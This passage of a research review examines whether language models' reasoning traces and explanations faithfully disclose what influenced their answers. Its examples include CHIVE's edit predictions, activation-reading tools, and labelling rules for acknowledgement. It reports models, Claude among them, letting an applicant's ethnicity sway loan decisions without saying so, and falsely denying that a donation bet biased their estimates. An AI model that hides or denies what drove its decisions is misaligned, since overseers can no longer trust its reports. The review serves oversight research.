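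The researchers picked these cases as illustrations and left a systematic study to future work. Even a full count of CHIVE's cases wouldn't show how often traces omit a cause in ordinary conversations, because the pipeline investigates only replies that Opus found surprising.

### Predicting what an edit will do

People who oversee a model usually have a transcript but no experiments, so it matters whether they can work out the cause of an odd answer by reading. The usual test is counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for free-form explanations. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

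In one example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in a Muslim-majority country. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it said no. On yes-or-no questions, readers who used GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations to predict the models' answers were right about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more convincing did not lead to better predictions. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so later studies added that comparison.

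Karvonen and colleagues turned CHIVE's experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had moved it by at most 15, and dropped those in between. The false claims are plausible because Opus had chosen each edit for testing. The researchers also removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

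A predictor model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers scored these estimates by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Opus scored 0.81, so it ranked the false claim higher in almost one in five such pairs.

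An overseer's job is harder than the predictor's, because the predictor is told in the claim which edit to consider. An overseer reading about *Phineas and Ferb* would have to think of list position unprompted. The test also counts small influences as no effect, including shifts of five points, which are typical of the hiring and loan studies.

On Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the predictor's score rose to 0.87. Karvonen and colleagues think the visible reasoning plausibly helped, but the pipeline found different behaviours in that run, so the claims also differed. Hiding the traces and asking about the same claims again would show how much the traces contribute.

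### Tools that read activations did not help

A model's activations might reveal a cause that its text leaves out. The probes on paired factual questions, for example, could partly predict which way a model would lean before it had written anything. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor use one of three tools, each of which had helped to uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model:

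- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features with short labels.

The predictor could call its tool up to five times per claim. The table shows AUROC for the claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
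|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, with or without reasoning.

The predictors did make use of the tools. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma had registered this limitation, and Opus correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would change nothing. In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly decided that the default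 setting was irrelevant, although it had judged this case correctly from the transcript alone.

The descriptions usually covered both the edited detail and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. A judge model found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Much of the descriptions' content may also be invented. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the released autoencoder for the same Gemma model and found that the source text did not support 76% of the claims in its descriptions. The descriptions still carried useful information, such as the topic of the text, but that adds little for a predictor that already has the transcript. Invented content can't explain why the other two tools failed.

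The tools could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions like the hiring study's removal of the directions for race and gender, because these would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast.

In a comment on the forum version, one of the researchers said the result made the tools seem less useful but did not test the strongest case for them. The tools may be more valuable where nobody can write a suitable edit, such as when checking whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic uses such tools to investigate questions like this when it evaluates new models. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that, for now, claims about causes based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence".

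### Training models to report their own influences

Another option is to train the model to disclose what influenced it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning traces that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed input. If a trace failed, the model rewrote it to be more informative and was then trained on the new version.

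With planted hints, the changed input was the same question without the hint. The 35-point gain mentioned earlier was on a score that combines two abilities of the second model, which acts as a monitor:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{share of real influences caught} \times \text{share of non-influences cleared}}$$

On one dataset, the share of real influences that the monitor caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. For ordinary questions, the changed input was a related question, perhaps about different items or with "most" changed to "least". The 2-point gain on these questions was in plain accuracy.

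The two gains are therefore on different scales, but comparing them is still useful. The model can disclose a planted hint to the monitor in one sentence, whereas an ordinary question has no single influence to disclose this way. The monitor could also predict the answers to ordinary questions fairly well without the trace, which left less room for improvement. On two of the four datasets, most of the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning traces.

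Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two kinds of training. Even among hints, training on cues for an answer hardly helped with cues against one.

Karvonen and colleagues instead trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on CHIVE's much more varied experiments. They showed each model its own transcripts and asked whether a given edit would change the behaviour. After training, both models were about as accurate on new cases as Opus 4.8 was when it read the same transcripts.

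This training did carry over to planted hints. Before it, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. Afterwards, when the hint was the user's opinion about a quarrel, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the hint had affected its answer and 9% of cases where it had not. The larger model still predicted a change in only 11% of cases where the hint had affected its answer.

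Training models to explain causes in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because they often confidently gave the wrong results for hypothetical experiments. Models seem considerably better at recognising a cause that someone else proposes than at naming it themselves.

It is also unclear whether the trained models use any internal information. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, which suggests the models had learned general patterns in that behaviour.

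*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a newer study from the research group Transluce, reached the opposite conclusion. It gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role, trained partly on CHIVE-style experiments, that answers questions about the model's own behaviour. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907 across five tests of problems such as flattery and false claims, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data. The observer's advantage over other methods was among the largest on the test that used the donation bets from *Value Leakage*.

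The comparison with the two outside models is less decisive than the gap makes it look. Both scored below the 0.828 reached by an outside model that read the transcripts without such training. The training may therefore have suited them badly. If so, the gap overstates what Qwen gains from access to its own internals. Most of these tests are also about what the model did, whereas CHIVE is about what it would have done after an edit.

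### Why explanations help in some studies

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that models' explanations of their own decisions are useful. They gave 18 models short profiles of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. A predictor saw the decision and a similar profile that differed in one or two features, then guessed the model's decision on that profile, with and without the explanation. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

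$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 9.6 of a possible 27.5 points, or a normalized gain of about 35%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one from a different model that had made the same decision, which is some evidence of self-knowledge.

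Qwen3-8B appears in both studies. Its explanations raised accuracy by 8 points on the profiles but gave no help with CHIVE's claims before training. It reasoned before answering in Mayne's study and not in CHIVE's main runs, which might matter. Mayne's non-reasoning Gemma models also gave useful explanations, however, so other differences probably matter more:

- A profile has a handful of labelled features, and the new profile changes one or two of them. A model that says it relied on age and chest pain has covered much of what the predictor needs. CHIVE's causes include parameter names and list positions, in behaviours selected for being surprising.
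- Without the explanation, Mayne's predictor saw only the model's decision. CHIVE's predictor always saw the full reply, which may already contain most of what an explanation would add.
- Stronger predictors gain less. In Mayne's study, explanations added 11.9 points for Qwen3-32B but only 4.8 for Gemini 3 Flash, which predicted better to begin with. Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' habit of expecting a changed decision when there was none.

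The usefulness of explanations for free-text answers also depends on the type of task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* reports that explanations helped users predict news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

In a further test on Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations in the reply predicted decisions better than reasoning traces did. The traces were about five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find. Asking for a short explanation may therefore reveal more about what influenced a decision than reading the trace.

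Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with a normalized gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, the gains for the two models tested were 9% and 3%.

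When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's race, sex or age made a misleading explanation no more likely. This result does not support the view, which the findings above might suggest, that explanations are weakest where there is a reason to leave something out. The explanations may have mentioned those attributes, or the attributes may have had little effect on the predictions.

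## Deciding whether the reasoning acknowledges an influence

Every finding of silence so far depends on a reader, usually another language model, deciding whether a trace acknowledged the influence. That decision is harder than it sounds. When a loan applicant's religion has affected the decision, the trace might leave religion out altogether, or it might:

- repeat the fact ("a Buddhist nurse from Ohio")
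- mention that religion could be having an effect, without settling whether it is
- dismiss religion as irrelevant
- cite religion as a reason
- deny that religion had any influence.

Dismissals and denials are easy to confuse. A dismissal such as "Religion is irrelevant to a loan" is a claim about what ought to matter, so it can be true even if religion swayed the model. An experiment can give good reason to doubt a denial such as "Religion did not affect my decision", because that is a claim about what happened.

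### One trace, three verdicts

Suppose a model refuses a loan but approves the same application when the religion is changed. Its trace for the refusal, invented here, reads:

> The applicant is a practising Buddhist. That is irrelevant to creditworthiness. The debt-to-income ratio is too high, so I will reject.

In their automated search, Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal as acknowledgement, so this trace would count in the model's favour.

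Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, sort traces into "relied", "discarded" and "unmentioned", and treat only "relied" traces as faithful. They would label this trace "discarded", and therefore unfaithful.

Betley and colleagues use four categories, from most to least candid: admits to bias, mentions bias, no mention of bias, and denies bias. If a model writes that it should not take something into account, and never contradicts this, their judge classifies the trace as denying bias. A trace stating that religion should not be considered would therefore rank below one that never mentions religion.

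The table shows how other sentences about religion would probably be judged. Betley and colleagues wrote their rules for other tasks, so their column is an adaptation.

| Sentence in the trace | Arcuschin | Balasubramanian | Betley |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about religion | Not acknowledged | Unmentioned, unfaithful | No mention of bias |
| "The applicant is a Buddhist nurse." | Not acknowledged | Discarded, unfaithful | No mention of bias |
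| "Religion could be colouring my view." | Probably acknowledged | Unclear | Mentions bias |
| "Religion is irrelevant here." | Acknowledged | Discarded, unfaithful | Denies bias |
| "Temple membership suggests stability." | Acknowledged | Relied, faithful | Admits to bias |

Each rule suits its study. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for factors that someone reading the traces would not think to check, and even a trace that dismisses a factor alerts the reader to it. Betley and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would mislead a user who believed it.

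The stricter rules matter when reasoning traces often mention a factor but never give it as a reason for the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues asked models that can read images whether the people in celebrity photographs had blond hair. The models' accuracy depended on whether the hair colour fitted the usual pattern for the person's gender. Many traces mentioned gender, but none gave it as a reason, so a search for the word "woman" would have wrongly counted many of them as acknowledging its influence.

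### Counting false denials

A denial is false only if the answer really was biased, which no single answer can show. Betley and colleagues therefore estimate the biased share from the overall pattern. If $p_0$ is the share of favourable answers without the influence and $p_1$ the share with it, then:

$$\text{biased share} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Suppose 90 of 100 estimates favour the good cause, when 50 would do so without the bet. The formula gives 80 biased answers, so the other 10 favourable answers were unbiased. Suppose also that of the 90 favourable traces, 5 admit bias, 15 mention it, 10 are silent and 60 deny it. The researchers assume, in the model's favour, that all 10 unbiased answers were among the denials, so at least 50 denials must be false.

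That minimum depends on the assumption that the bias affects answers regardless of where they would otherwise have landed. If it affected only answers that would have landed on the bad side, 40 would be biased and the minimum would fall to 10. Betley and colleagues consider this alternative implausible, with some reason, but the choice of assumption greatly changes the count.

### How well people and models agree

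Arcuschin and colleagues tested the labelling itself on 100 traces from their three tasks. Two of the researchers labelled each trace, and so did eight language models. The two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.737. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each said yes at random at their usual rate. The published figures imply that one person said yes to 37 traces and the other to 48, and that they agreed on 87. Chance agreement would be 0.37 × 0.48 + 0.63 × 0.52, or about 50.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.74, which means they achieved roughly three-quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. Researchers often accept a kappa above 0.67.

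The eight models scored between 0.66 and 0.79 against the human consensus. GPT-5-mini, which did the labelling in the actual search, scored 0.67 and was right on 84 traces. It mislabelled 10% of the traces the humans found clear and 33% of those they found uncertain.

Calculating from the published scores, GPT-5-mini had 13 false positives and 3 false negatives. It tended to treat any discussion of a loan's purpose or an applicant's work history as citing that factor. However, the consensus seems to count a trace as acknowledging a factor only if both people said it did. The 13 traces on which they disagreed would then all count as "no", and some of GPT-5-mini's false positives may be among them.

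Over-detecting acknowledgment makes the search miss some unacknowledged biases. This error is fairly safe when the goal is to report only correct findings, but it would inflate an estimate of how often models acknowledge an influence.

Over-detection is unlikely to explain the clearest findings, such as Claude Sonnet 4 almost never mentioning ethnicity in loan decisions, because it would have raised their citation rates. The search's exact 30% limit on citation rates also matters less than it might, because only 8% of the 1,042 combinations of factor and model with flips to check had rates between 20% and 40%.

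### Three classifiers on the same traces

A larger test shows how far the choice of rule can move a result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young applied three classifiers to 10,276 traces from planted-hint tests, all from cases where the hint had changed the answer:

- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgement in 74.4%.
- The same list, backed by a panel of three language models for traces that matched no pattern, found it in 82.6%.
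- Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found it in 69.7%.

The 74.4% figure is doubtful because the paper's breakdown by hint type implies about 82% for the patterns alone. The 12.9-point gap between the other two methods, which Young also reports in *Lie to Me*, is consistent with both breakdowns.

The two methods disagreed most about the hint that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. The patterns and panel found acknowledgement in 97.3% of those traces, and Sonnet in 53.9%. The patterns and panel alone found it in 883 traces, and Sonnet alone in 2. Kappa was 0.06, which means agreement was barely better than chance.

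In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the problem, and writes that it also gets B. The pattern list counts the mention as an acknowledgment. Sonnet does not, because it treats the working as independent and finds that the model did not give the professor's view as a reason. Young considers both readings defensible. But the model chose a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is hard to believe, and counting the trace as an acknowledgment seems generous.

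The choice of classifier also changes how types of influence and models compare. The earlier figures from these tests, 79.4% acknowledgement for stolen answer keys and 35.5% for claims about a previous conversation, came from Sonnet. The patterns and panel give 88.4% and 68.6%, a gap of 20 points instead of 44. Switching from the patterns and panel to Sonnet also moves Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh among the 12 models and OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third. Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which classifier is more accurate.

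### Grok's openness

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast shows what happens when a study reports only unmentioned biases. On unedited university applications, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok cited applicants' perceived minority status in 67.5% of traces, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. It inferred ethnicity from surnames, schools and essay themes, and wrote that one applicant's likely background "adds diversity value".

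Thirty factors counted as unmentioned biases in at least one other model, but only three of them did in Grok. According to the paper's main account, 13 of the other 27 did not count because Grok mentioned them. Two gender factors in admissions had citation rates of 33.3% and 30.8%, just over the limit for an unmentioned bias.

The researchers say Grok's underlying biases still exist. This is likely, since the search found unmentioned leanings in Grok on race in hiring and gender in loans. But they go too far in saying the minority-status bias operates identically in Grok and GPT-4.1. The search dropped that factor for Grok before testing any edited applications, so nobody measured its effect on Grok.

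In admissions, Grok cited demographics as a point in the applicant's favour. In loan decisions, it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Both count as acknowledgement under the study's formal definition, but the study's discussion of limitations treats the loan remarks as mentions that the detector should not have counted. The admissions remarks show a reader what may have influenced the decision, while the loan remarks only suggest a factor to check and could be falsely reassuring.

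### Summaries and shortened traces

A judge can label only the text it receives. The raw traces that Betley and colleagues obtained from Claude Opus 4.8 were three to four times as long as the summaries, but in the donation task the summaries contained admissions more often. A summary might state that an estimate was "still below the 31M threshold, so I need to reconsider my assumptions". The judge labels that an admission because it links the revision to the bet. The raw trace probably contained both thoughts without linking them, though the researchers did not compare raw and summarised versions of the same trace.

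The difference between raw and summarised traces varies by task. When Opus 4.8 was asked to choose an activity at random, none of its raw traces acknowledged picking a favourite, but they acknowledged more often than the summaries that the choice couldn't be truly random. On the question about artificial general intelligence, raw and summarised traces scored about the same. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that they missed some acknowledgements by OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini because they relied on summaries and other indirect views of the reasoning. A score based on summaries can therefore be too high or too low.

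Cutting a trace short causes a similar problem. The panel in Young's tests saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens. One model's median trace was 3,818 tokens long, so the panel would have missed any acknowledgement after that point.

### The trace and the reply

Most users read only the reply. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in the traces and replies of the same 12 models, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed a hint:

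| | Reply mentions the hint | Reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace does not** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the replies would have missed most of the mentions. The size of the gap between traces and replies is less certain, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which a long trace is more likely than a short reply to contain by chance. Chance matches can't explain the most extreme result, from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which used a hint-related word in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 replies.

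In one of the supposedly random choices that Betley and colleagues collected, Opus 4.8 picked a sunset drive over bear hunting. The summary of its trace described the choice as only pseudo-random, but in its reply the model told the user that a mental coin had landed tails. In the donation task, a monitoring model read text with all the numbers removed. For every model tested, it was much worse at detecting the bet's influence from replies than from traces.

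Their ranking of categories can hide this difference. In the donation task, Claude mostly left the bet out of its replies, while in its traces it often denied being biased. The replies get a better label than the traces, although a suspicious reader would learn more from the denials. Betley and colleagues say that drawing attention to a possible bias is more helpful than not mentioning it.

### A labelling protocol

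Young recommends publishing the full instructions given to a judge, using at least two classifiers and reporting a range. Together with the problems above, that suggests the following procedure:

1. Label the raw trace, the summary and the reply separately, in full, and state which one each result describes.
2. Use separate labels for a factor that is absent, repeated, mentioned as a possible influence, dismissed, denied or cited as a reason. Calculate yes-or-no rates afterwards, so that other researchers can apply their own rule.
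3. Settle borderline cases in advance. For example, Betley and colleagues decided that one clear admission outweighs any number of denials.
4. Hide details that would let the judge infer the influence from the answer itself. Betley and colleagues replaced every number with an X.
5. Have two people label a sample from the actual task, including unclear cases. Report how they resolved disagreements, and give the judge's false alarms and misses separately as well as kappa.
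6. Run a second judge model on the same text, and report the results under both a lenient and a strict rule.
7. Measure each factor's effect on decisions even when the traces acknowledge it, so that an open model isn't mistaken for a neutral one.

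## Whether group-level bias without mention is unfaithful reasoning

In one of the loan applications that Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor in Dayton, Ohio, reports an income of $156,564 and asks for $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. When the application described Thompson as Caucasian, the model called the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the loan. When it described Thompson as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. The published excerpts from the two reasoning traces don't mention ethnicity.

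Over 1,490 such pairs, Claude approved the minority applicant 6 percentage points more often, and its traces hardly ever cited ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is unfaithful. The inference runs as follows:

1. Changing an attribute shifts the decisions across many cases.
2. The traces almost never cite that attribute.
3. Therefore the traces are unfaithful.

Good evidence supports the first two steps. The third depends on how much a trace must include to be faithful, and on whether a pattern across 1,490 pairs is evidence about the trace for one applicant.

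### The case for calling it unfaithful

Thompson's income can't explain why the two decisions differ, because it is the same in both. Someone who read only the refusal would wrongly expect the model to treat that income as suspect in any janitor's application. If people read traces to understand and predict decisions, a trace that omits what changed the decision is inadequate, whether or not the omission was deliberate. Arcuschin and colleagues state that their concern does not depend on deliberate concealment. Karvonen and Marks also treat hiring bias that the model's reasoning doesn't mention as unfaithful reasoning.

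Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out what a faithful trace would need. They name four conditions and consider all of them necessary:

- causal relevance, meaning that each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would change the answer
- causal dependence, meaning that the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from an ulterior motive
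- completeness, meaning that the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the answer
- soundness, meaning that the steps meet the proper standards of logic, law or whatever else applies.

They are unsure whether to require soundness, since a model may really have reasoned badly. They also don't expect a trace to report every internal computation. But an attribute that reverses a decision seems clearly to be a critical cause of it, so Claude's loan traces fail the completeness condition even if they meet every other one.

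Barez and colleagues consider some failures worse than others. When a bias drives the answer and the model rationalises it, they call the trace actively misleading, because the stated process isn't the one that operated. When a model uses an unstated shortcut alongside its stated reasoning, the trace is only incomplete, and they call it lossy but not false. We can't tell from the two decisions alone whether Claude's doubts about the income helped produce its refusal of Thompson, which would make the trace lossy, or merely accompanied it, which would make the trace actively misleading.

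### The case for calling it incomplete

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have confused unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer's computation is spread across many components at once, and putting it into a sequence of sentences inevitably loses information. A chain of thought might therefore omit an influence simply because it compresses the computation.

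Suppose a model approves loans that score at least 50. An applicant earns 49 points from income, credit history and debt, and 2 more for belonging to a minority. A short account of the score could reasonably leave out those 2 points, but the applicant would not have got the loan without them. A trace that omits them can be a fair summary of what the model weighed, yet it doesn't explain why this applicant succeeded when an otherwise identical one failed. Auditors of discrimination usually want that explanation, so the compression argument seems weaker for them than for someone who wants a general picture of the model's reasoning.

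The instructions in the loan test slightly support the compression argument. The model had to consider "all relevant factors", but it did not have to list everything that influenced it. It could therefore omit ethnicity as irrelevant to a loan and still follow the prompt.

Zaman and Srivastava also ran experiments that planted hints in questions requiring several steps of reasoning. In some models, more than half of the traces that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful counted as faithful on other measures. On a new measure, faithful@k, models mentioned the hint more often when they had more tokens for reasoning, with rates as high as 90% in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava infer that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness.

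The 90% figure may be higher than the share of individual traces that mention the hint. The name faithful@k resembles pass@k, a standard measure that credits a model if any of k attempts succeeds. If faithful@k works the same way, a model that mentioned the hint in only one trace out of five would still score 89% with ten attempts.

Token limits are also an unlikely explanation for the loan results. Claude could write up to 6,000 tokens about an application of a few sentences, and its citation rate for ethnicity was 1.7% in the cases where the decision flipped. If every trace had that chance of citing ethnicity, ten attempts would produce at least one citation only about 16% of the time. Compression may explain why traces omit some factors, but not why they almost always omit ethnicity.

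### Reasoning that an attribute nudges

A third view is that the stated reasoning produces the decision, while the attribute affects which reasons the model comes up with. As a model writes, it repeatedly chooses which fact to emphasise, whether to raise a doubt and whether to reconsider. Ethnicity might make each choice slightly more or less likely without the model mentioning it. In Thompson's case, it would have affected whether Claude asked how a janitor could earn so much, and the suspicion raised by that question would then have led to the refusal.

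The individual nudges could be too small for anyone to see by reading. Raising an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 53.7% multiplies the odds by about 1.16. If that effect were spread evenly over ten choices, each would need to change the odds by only 1.5%.

Researchers have tested this idea on a small DeepSeek reasoning model with planted hints. They collected traces in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the opening sentences of each trace, stopping at different points, and had the model continue 100 times from each point. In general, the more of the trace they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, it must have been influencing the answer through the pasted text.

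A related experiment with résumés is closer to the loan case. An applicant's ethnicity and gender affected how often a model remarked that the applicant was too senior for a mid-level job, and whether it then presented that seniority as an advantage. Resampling from different points in the traces showed that such remarks affected the final evaluation. Zaman and Srivastava report a similar result for planted hints: some hints changed the answer through the trace even though the trace never mentioned them. They used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step.

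These results make it less likely that the visible reasoning is always irrelevant to the answer, but they are not very reassuring for oversight. When the researchers asked other models to find the flaw in nudged traces, even frontier models often accepted the argument, although they could easily answer the same question on its own. A nudged trace may causally affect the answer and still mislead its reader, because every step in it looks reasonable.

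### Biased answers without biased-looking reasoning

If an attribute works through small choices of emphasis, decisions can be biased even when the reasoning doesn't look biased. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how closely bias in reasoning tracks bias in answers. They gave five small models questions from BBQ, a benchmark for stereotyping by age, race, religion and other characteristics. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each piece of reasoning was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was positive for most types of bias but always below 0.6.

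This fits the nudge account, but measurement error would have weakened the correlation anyway. The researchers counted every answer that differed from the benchmark's correct one as biased, including ordinary mistakes, and Llama's judgements must also contain errors. If each label correlated at 0.8 with what it was meant to measure, and the errors were independent, a perfect relationship between biased reasoning and biased answers would appear as a correlation of only 0.64. The result is therefore weak evidence that one really occurs without the other.

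Rajwal and colleagues also inserted reasoning into the prompts. Biased reasoning that a model had written itself made its answers worse, and unbiased reasoning generally made them better. Reasoning from a different model helped less. So reasoning text can influence the answer, although some of the inserted reasoning probably stated or implied a conclusion that the model could have copied.

Unbiased answers would not show that the reasoning was faithful either. If the stated grounds fully explained the decision, two applications with the same grounds would get the same decision, apart from chance. A systematic difference therefore shows that the explanation leaves something out. But a model might refuse an applicant under both descriptions because the application was hopeless, even though ethnicity had affected how it reasoned. Barez and colleagues note that a trace can also be coherent and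 consistent while the model relies on an unstated shortcut, which only an examination of its internal workings would reveal.

### How many flips the attribute explains

Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one response to each version of an application, so some of the flips in individual cases are probably due to chance.

The paper's religion result shows how to estimate the number of flipped decisions. Claude approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often (p = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷). If the 2,500 inputs given in the caption were all tested as pairs, this would imply roughly 220 flips in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. But 2,500 seems to be the size of the dataset, not the number of pairs tested. By the paper's method, a 95% confidence interval for 2,500 pairs could be at most 5.5 points wide, and the appendix gives one 6.6 points wide. The appendix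 also marks this test as having stopped early.

The religion counts below are therefore reconstructed, assuming that the test stopped at 1,490 pairs, as Claude's ethnicity test did, and that the researchers used McNemar's test with the usual continuity correction. Under these assumptions, only one split matches both the published effect and the p-value. The ethnicity counts come from the same calculation, but the paper states the number of pairs for that test.

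| | Religion | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,490 (assumed) | 1,490 |
| Only the minority applicant approved | 88 | 117 |
| Only the majority applicant approved | 33 | 28 |
| Excess flips | 55 | 89 |
| Traces in flipped pairs that cite the attribute | 30 of 242 | 5 of 290 |
| Excess flips with no citation, at least | 25 | 84 |

If chance flips are equally common in both directions, then with 33 flips against minority religions, about 33 of the 88 in their favour would be expected by chance, leaving an excess of 55. Religion may have affected more than 55 decisions, because it could have hurt the minority applicant in some of the 33 unfavourable flips.

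The published citation rates, 12.4% for religion and 1.7% for ethnicity, appear to be shares of individual traces. The ethnicity rate matches 5 of 290 traces but can't be a share of the 145 pairs, since two pairs would be 1.4% and three would be 2.1%. The minimum in the last row is for the case where every citation occurred in a different pair and all those pairs were excess flips. For religion, that leaves 25 excess flips in which neither trace cites religion.

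The religion figure is uncertain because of sampling error. The 95% range for the excess is about 34 to 76, and at the lower end only four flips must have gone unmentioned. For ethnicity the range is about 66 to 112, so even at the lower end at least 61 flips went unmentioned. The claim that some of Claude's loan decisions depended on an attribute mentioned in neither trace is therefore secure for ethnicity but only probable for religion.

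Even for ethnicity, nobody can identify which decisions it changed. About 28 of the 117 flips in favour of minority applicants would have happened by chance, so if Thompson's case were a random draw from the 117, the probability that ethnicity made the difference would be about 76%. For a random flip in favour of a minority religion, it would be 63%. Both probabilities are fairly high, but a claim that a particular trace is unfaithful needs stronger evidence.

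Comparing the two versions also can't show which trace is unfaithful. If Claude gave minority applicants an advantage, the reasoning for the approval omits this, and the reasoning for the refusal may accurately describe Claude's normal standard. If Claude penalised majority applicants, the omission is in the reasoning for the refusal. A third version that didn't state the applicant's ethnicity would help distinguish these cases.

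### False denials in the donation bet

Betley and colleagues also estimate how many answers in a whole set were biased. In the donation task, their formula assumes that a biased answer always favours the good cause, so if 90% of estimates favour it instead of 50%, then 80% of the answers were biased. Counting excess flips would give 40%, the difference between 90% and 50%. The formula's assumption is reasonable in this task because a model biased towards the good cause can nearly always give a number that favours it. The same assumption would be odd for loans, where a biased decision would always have to favour approval, however bad the application.

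Betley and colleagues count denials as false only when the more candid traces are too few to account for the bias. The results depend heavily on the model and on which text the judge read:

| Text | What accounts for the bias |
|---|---|
| Traces of Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Admissions, to a large extent |
| Summarised traces of Claude models | Denials, for a large share |
| Raw traces of Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly denials |
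| Replies to the user, all models | Almost entirely silence |

The method is as generous to the models as the data allow, so if the formula's assumption holds, many of Claude's claims to be ignoring the bet must have been false.

The result is much weaker when the bias is small. On the question about the AI bubble, 39% of Opus 4.8's raw traces denied bias, but there were enough traces without a denial to account for all the bias, so the minimum number of false denials was zero. Some of those denials may well have been false, but the method can't prove it.

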